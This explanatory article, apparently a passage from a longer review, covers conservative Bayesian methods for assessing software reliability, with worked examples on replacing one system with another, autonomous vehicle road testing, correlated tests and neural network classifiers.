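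Their own best case suggests that something simpler would give useful results, although they argued that it would not. If the assessor drops the percentile for R and keeps only its upper limit, the final doubt rises only from 0.0005 to 0.0008. Nearly all of the reduction in doubt comes from the second percentile for θPP and the limit on R.

### Replacing an old system with a better one

Often the most relevant earlier system is the one that the new system replaces. Regulators already accept safety arguments based on comparison with an existing system. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety "globally at least equivalent". *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues,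 2020), which Zhao co-wrote, formalises such arguments mathematically. The assessor states a confidence c that the new system B has a pfd no higher than that of the old system A, along with some beliefs about A. The method then uses these to find the highest expected pfd for B after n failure-free tests.

Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that A's pfd is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that B is no worse than A. Before any testing, B's expected pfd could be as high as 0.11, because the two doubts can add up to 11% and B might always fail if either belief is wrong. A thousand failure-free tests reduce this upper limit to 0.00104, but no number of tests can bring it below 0.001, because the stated beliefs allow A to be exactly at its bound and B to be exactly as good as A. This would be true even if the assessor were certain that B is no worse than A.

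Allowing for possible perfection removes it, as it does for a single system. If A has a 50% probability of being perfect and there is a 10% doubt that B is no worse than A, the probability that B is perfect is at least 40%. Ten thousand failure-free tests now reduce B's worst-case expected pfd to 0.000037.

Littlewood and colleagues proved that using A's pfd distribution as the prior for B is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. In one example, A's pfd distribution has a mean of about 0.001, and B passes 10,000 tests. Using A's distribution as the prior gives B an expected pfd of 0.000083, but the worst case is 0.000138. After 100,000 tests, the worst case is about three times the figure obtained from A's distribution. In the worst case, B improves on A only where A's pfd is high, and then only to a middling pfd. Passing the tests would soon have ruled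 out the high values, but a system with a middling pfd is more likely to pass and may still fail later.

The confidence that B is no worse also needs its own support. Fixing one fault can introduce another, and a component that meets its specification more reliably can still make the whole system worse if the specification is wrong. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment that seems no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no harder on it.

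### How much of A's record carries over to B?

In their 2020 study of vehicles, Zhao and colleagues used operating records from two versions, A and B, to work out how confident an assessor could be in a bound on B's probability of a fatality per mile. B can be an updated version of A, or the same vehicle in a new city. Their theorem treats this probability as unknown for both A and B. The assessor states a confidence θ that A meets the engineering goal ε, and a confidence φ that B is no worse than A. The assessor also states a lowest possible probability for both, since tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

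If θ + φ is at most 1, the guaranteed confidence in B is zero. Otherwise the worst-case prior contains three possibilities:

- A and B both exactly meet the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- A and B are both just worse than the claimed bound, with probability 1 − θ.
- A has the lowest possible rate and B is just worse than the claimed bound, with probability 1 − φ.

Fatality-free miles driven by A are strong evidence against both versions being just worse than the bound, but only miles driven by B can make it less likely that A is nearly perfect and B is inadequate.

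In the worked example, the claimed bound is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile, the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. The goal is a hundred times lower, θ is 0.9 and the lowest possible rate is 10⁻¹⁵. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough for 95% confidence that A itself meets the bound. For the same confidence in B, no further miles are necessary if φ is 1. B needs about 19 million if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million if φ is 0.8. (One sentence in the paper describes this claim as "100 times safer than humans", but that is the goal for A. The claim for B is parity with human drivers.)

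The theorem's formula gives the following requirements for other distances, in millions of miles that B must drive without a fatality. For φ = 0.8 after 69 million miles, it gives a figure nearer to 177 million.

| Fatality-free miles by A | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 79 | 194 |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 | 177 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 167 |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 |
| 100 billion | 0 | 867 | 1,167 |

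With φ = 0.8, B needs far more miles than A did, even with credit for A's record. The assessor was 90% confident that A met the goal, but the stated beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence for B. An assessor who could justify 90% confidence in B directly would do better to test B without relying on A's record.

The lower rows show that very long success by A eventually weakens the case for B. A vehicle that exactly meets the goal would have a fatality about once in nine billion miles. If A drives much further than that without a fatality, it is probably better than the goal. In the worst-case prior, A beats the goal only in the possibility that pairs a nearly perfect A with an inadequate B. A's success therefore makes that pairing more probable, and B has to drive more miles to bring the probability back down.

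### Stating the improvement more precisely

It is implausible that an excellent A would make B inadequate. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) looks more closely at the evidence behind φ. Sometimes the reason to expect an improvement applies whatever A's true pfd is. For example, B may be A with a known fault removed or a separate safety monitor added. A can also represent operation in a harsh test environment and B operation in the real one, if the testers made the most failure-prone types of demand more frequent than in real use.

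The evidence is different if the only reason to expect B to be better is its better development process. That expectation is about what the two processes usually produce, and A may have been an unusually good product of the weaker one. A long flawless record for A makes this more likely, so it should reduce confidence that B is at least as good as A, but not enough to expect B to miss its target.

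Salako and colleagues let the assessor state a separate confidence in improvement for different ranges of A's pfd, as well as a confidence that B meets the engineering goal. That belief about B can greatly change how many miles B must drive. In their vehicle example, with rounded rates and θ = 0.9, assessing one version alone takes 75.5 million miles. If A has driven that far and φ is 0.95, the formula requires another 79 million miles from B when the belief about the goal covers only A, but 51 million when it covers both versions.

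Even with beliefs about both versions, the worst case gives counterintuitive results when A has driven only a short distance. A single fatality-free mile by A raises B's requirement from 75.5 to about 81 million miles. Before that mile, the worst-case prior gives some probability to the combination of an A that always fails and a B that meets the goal. A's first success rules out that combination, which removes its contribution to the probability that B meets the goal.

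Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such priors, and advise assessors to return to the evidence when one appears. The assessor may have left out a justified belief or translated the evidence wrongly. But the strange prior may also be the limit of a series of plausible ones, in which case the assessor cannot discard it just because its result is unwelcome.

For a repaired fault or an added monitor, the missing belief may be that B is equally likely to be an improvement whatever A's pfd is. Salako and colleagues showed that A's failure-free record then leaves φ unchanged. As that record grows, the guaranteed confidence that B meets the bound would therefore approach at least φ instead of collapsing. They solved the problem only for a weaker version of this belief, applied to three broad ranges of A's pfd. Within the lowest range, the worst-case prior can still pair a nearly perfect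 A with an inadequate B, so the confidence still collapses. They left the full version to future work.

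## Autonomous vehicles and machine learning

Until 2019, published CBI methods assumed that the system passed every test. That suits a reactor protection system, which engineers would withdraw and repair after a failure, but not self-driving cars, because a fleet that drives far enough to provide useful evidence will probably have some serious crashes. Its driving software also relies on machine learning, so engineers cannot check the design against requirements as they would with conventional software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Zhao, Robu, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and David Flynn, extended CBI to records that contain failures. The same five also wrote the 2020 study of vehicles.

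### Counting failures

The unknown quantity is now x, the probability of a fatal event per mile. Zhao and colleagues treat miles as i.i.d. tests, so the probability of k fatal events in n miles is proportional to xᵏ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. As before, the assessor has confidence θ that x is no greater than the engineering goal ε. The lowest posterior confidence in a claimed bound p above ε is

x₁ᵏ(1−x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏθ / [x₁ᵏ(1−x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏθ + x₂ᵏ(1−x₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ(1−θ)].

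The worst-case prior puts probability θ at x₁ and the remaining probability at x₂. With no failures, x₁ is ε and x₂ is just above p, which gives the failure-free formula.

A fatality can move x₁ to the other end of its range. Among good cars, the one that only just meets the goal is the least likely to drive n miles without a fatality, while the one with a fatality rate closest to zero is the least likely to have one. If the prior could put all of θ at a fatality rate of zero, a single fatality would rule out every good car in the prior, and the guaranteed confidence would be zero however far the fleet then drove.

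This is why the assessor also has to state a floor, the lowest possible rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵. After one fatality, the worst-case prior in their example keeps θ at this floor until the fleet has driven about 106 billion miles. Beyond that distance, x₁ moves back to ε, because a car that just met the goal would be expected to have had about 12 fatalities, and a record of only one is less likely for that car than for a car at the floor.

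### How many miles?

Zhao and colleagues compare their results with a widely cited study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The RAND study's classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate of fatal events is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. With the goal still set at one-hundredth of that rate, CBI requires 69 million miles if θ is 0.9, as before, but 476 million if θ is 0.1.

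When the 2020 study appeared, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, less than a third of the lowest figure. Manufacturers also typically update their software during testing, and a human driver usually has to be ready to take over, so not all of these miles count as tests of one finished, driverless car.

The advantage of a strong prior disappears after one fatality. For a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ and one fatality, Zhao and colleagues report that CBI with θ = 0.9 requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 243 million for the classical method. For 43 fatalities and a bound of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20% better than human drivers, CBI requires 78.9 billion miles and the classical method 4.97 billion. They argue that the difference serves public safety because CBI avoids optimistic assumptions hidden in the prior.

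However, the classical figures in this comparison support a weaker claim than the CBI figures do. Forty-three fatalities in 4.97 billion miles is a rate of about 8.7 × 10⁻⁹, and no classical test can give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the one observed. Those miles support only parity with human drivers. The classical figure for one fatality has the same problem, and is even lower than the 275 million miles required with no fatality at all. Applying both methods to parity throughout gives a fairer comparison:

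| Fatalities | Classical | CBI, θ = 0.9 | CBI, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 69 million | 476 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.56 billion | 1.96 billion |
| 43 | 5.1 billion | 64.0 billion | 64.4 billion |

One fatality raises the classical requirement by about 60%, but it multiplies the CBI requirement for θ = 0.9 by more than 20. It also makes θ much less important. The floor has more influence after a fatality, because a car just above the bound is about 11 million times more likely than a car at the floor to have a fatality in a given mile. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement after one fatality from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million.

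Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ fatal events per mile, the whole country would have one fatal event in about three centuries. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ only as an illustration and say that assessors would estimate the floor from historical accident statistics. An assessor with a real fleet would need to justify the floor as carefully as they justify θ.

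Zhao and colleagues also consider a company whose car has a fatal crash, and which blames bad luck and asks to continue testing the same car. If the crash came after 69 million miles without a fatality, the company would need about 1.5 billion more to restore its claim of parity. A longer fatality-free record supports a stricter claim, which usually takes more driving to restore. But as the claim approaches ε, the extra distance levels off at 1/ε, or about 9.2 billion miles.

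Less demanding claims are feasible to test. For a farm or industrial vehicle in a restricted area, a bound of 10⁻³ per mile might be enough, and the earlier figure of 830 failure-free tests would then correspond to 830 miles without a failure.

### What could justify θ = 0.9?

An assessor who uses the figure of 69 million miles must be 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on a separate safety subsystem with a simple task, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, because they do not expect the machine learning itself to justify it. If the subsystem does not use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods and may be able to argue that it has no faults. This resembles the earlier argument for a simple second channel in a reactor protection system.

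The comparison with a reactor is imperfect, however, because a reactor's protection system can act on a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, while a car's safety subsystem has to recognise a pedestrian or a stopped lorry before it can respond. If the subsystem relies on the car's learned perception for this, verifying the braking logic does not show that the car will brake when it should. Zhao and colleagues say only that such subsystems could "possibly" avoid machine learning, and in the 2019 paper they describe the problem of supporting strong enough prior beliefs as unsolved.

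They also point out that a subsystem's success depends on which dangerous situations the driving software gets into. Retraining the software changes those situations, so a subsystem that worked well with one version may work less well with the next. This weakens their assumption that x stays constant during testing. They defend it as a first approximation, arguing that the subsystem may keep the whole car's failure rate low and steady while the learned software changes.

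### Takeovers by human drivers

Fatalities are too rare to show whether a car is improving from month to month, but takeovers by the human driver are much more common. California requires companies to report these takeovers, which it calls "disengagements". For the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 of them from 51 months of Waymo's tests. They used software reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in the intervals between failures as developers fix faults. They checked how well several models had predicted earlier takeovers, corrected the models' biases, and estimated a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover.

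They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily because they distrust the car or find the ride uncomfortable. At other times neither the driver nor the car notices a danger, and luck prevents a crash. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers can become rarer partly because drivers miss more dangers. Judging companies by their takeover rates would also encourage them to reduce takeovers rather than make their cars safer.

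Even with a complete and accurate record of dangerous events, a growth model can forecast wrongly, because a car that has improved on average over many updates can still become worse after the latest one. The model would continue to forecast improvement until the new version failed, but a safety decision depends on how that version performs.

Zhao and colleagues think growth models might supply the prior for CBI. Analysts would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the data and add the dangers that drivers missed. They would also have to show that the model's predictions made with, say, 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked at such high levels.

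### When tests influence one another

All these results assume i.i.d. tests, but a car that meets a sudden change in driving conditions may make several mistakes in a row. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to be unsure whether tests are independent, but it requires a full prior for the pfd and covers only failure-free tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) removes both restrictions.

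They use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz with two unknowns, the pfd x and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is larger than x, failures tend to come in runs, and so do successes. If λ is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate. The assessor states a probability δ that λ is larger than x and another probability that it is smaller. After a failure-free record, the possibility of alternation has almost no effect on the result, but δ can have a very large effect.

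In this model, the chance of passing all n tests is

(1−x)[1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ is 1, the system repeats its first result forever. The expression in square brackets is then also 1, and the chance of passing is 1−x for any number of tests. The worst-case prior assigns probability δ to such a system with a pfd just above the claimed bound. After the first success, further successes provide no evidence against this system, while a good system with a pfd of ε becomes gradually less likely to have passed every test. The guaranteed confidence therefore rises at first, peaks and then falls towards zero.

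In the earlier example with ε = 10⁻⁴, p = 10⁻³ and θ = 0.9, independent tests give 95% confidence after about 830 successes. Salako and Zhao's formula shows how even a small doubt about independence affects this:

| Prior probability of positive correlation, δ | Tests needed for 95% confidence | Confidence falls below 95% again after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | never |
| 1% | 1,010 | 15,600 |
| 3% | 2,130 | 4,250 |
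| 5% | impossible | – |

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a program with an engineering goal of 10⁻⁵ passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the program's pfd is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If δ is only 0.35%, the 99% bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

Confidence does not eventually fall if there is some probability that the system is perfect, because a perfect system also passes any number of tests. If θ is that probability, confidence rises towards a limit of θ/[θ + (1−p)δ].

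Few engineers would expect a program to repeat its first result forever. Salako and Zhao suggest more realistic reasons why an unreliable program might keep passing, such as test demands that are easier than real ones or a checking procedure that misses failures. More tests of the same kind would not reveal either problem, so the assessor needs evidence about the testing itself. If the concern is only that failures come in runs, a limit on λ would help. In the example above, ruling out runs that average ten failures or more would let the guaranteed confidence rise towards certainty again.

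Paradoxically, one observed failure can also help support a reliability claim. A record containing both a failure and a success rules out a system that repeats its first result forever. If enough successes follow the failure, the guaranteed confidence can approach certainty, whereas with an unbroken series of successes it would eventually fall. A failure also shows that the tests can trigger one and that the checking procedure can detect it.

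This benefit requires much more testing. Each further failure substantially increases the number of successes required, and consecutive failures increase it even more. If the prior beliefs set δ at least as large as θ and the record contains a few isolated failures, the guaranteed confidence remains zero however many successes follow.

### Neural networks and robots

CBI can also help to assess one part of a larger system. According to Zhao and colleagues, by 2019 researchers had used it to estimate the parameters for catastrophic failure in software that verifies a robot's behaviour while it operates. In this case, CBI provides an input to a larger model of the robot rather than an assessment of the whole machine.

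For a neural network that classifies images, the equivalent of the pfd is the generalisation error, the probability that it misclassifies an input in real use. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues proposed a way to obtain a prior for this error. Verification tools can sometimes prove that a network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of a known one. If that label is correct for the known input, and the right answer does not change within that distance, the network classifies all of those inputs correctly.

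The network can then be wrong only outside the verified neighbourhoods, so ε is the probability that a real input falls outside them. θ is the assessor's confidence in the assumptions behind this argument, including that the verification tool works properly. CBI combines this prior with operating data and can return the expected error, confidence in a bound on the error, or the chance of handling a number of future inputs correctly. Zhao and colleagues illustrated the method with calculations and a one-dimensional diagram, and left case studies on real networks to future work.

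The method may be hard to apply to images, which have thousands of dimensions. Small neighbourhoods around known images might cover almost nothing a camera will see, in which case ε would be close to 1 and the prior would be almost useless. Zhao and colleagues also had no rigorous way to choose θ, and described this as a problem for every safety argument that depends on judging confidence.

They also suggest a version of perfection for neural networks. Some error is unavoidable when people disagree about the right label for an image, but better design and training could in principle remove the rest. An assessor might therefore state some confidence that only the unavoidable error remains.

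In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues, including Zhao, present their work partly as a more practical way to obtain the prior that the 2020 vehicle study had taken as given. They estimate from data how often different inputs occur in real use and how likely the network is to misclassify inputs close to each known one. They then combine the two to estimate the overall probability of misclassification.

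This approach does not require a proof that the network makes no mistakes near a known input. Dong and colleagues argue that such proofs are seldom achievable and that the proportion of mistakes matters more in practice. They compare the network's answers with the true labels, because a classifier that labels every image "dog" is consistent but unreliable. They tested their methods on synthetic and benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

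A misclassification rate differs from the probability of a fatal event per mile, because many errors are harmless and other parts of the vehicle may correct the dangerous ones. Dong and colleagues propose connecting the two with fault trees, diagrams that show how failures of individual components can combine to cause an accident. The assessor would then need to justify the probabilities in the tree as well as the estimate of the network's misclassification rate.
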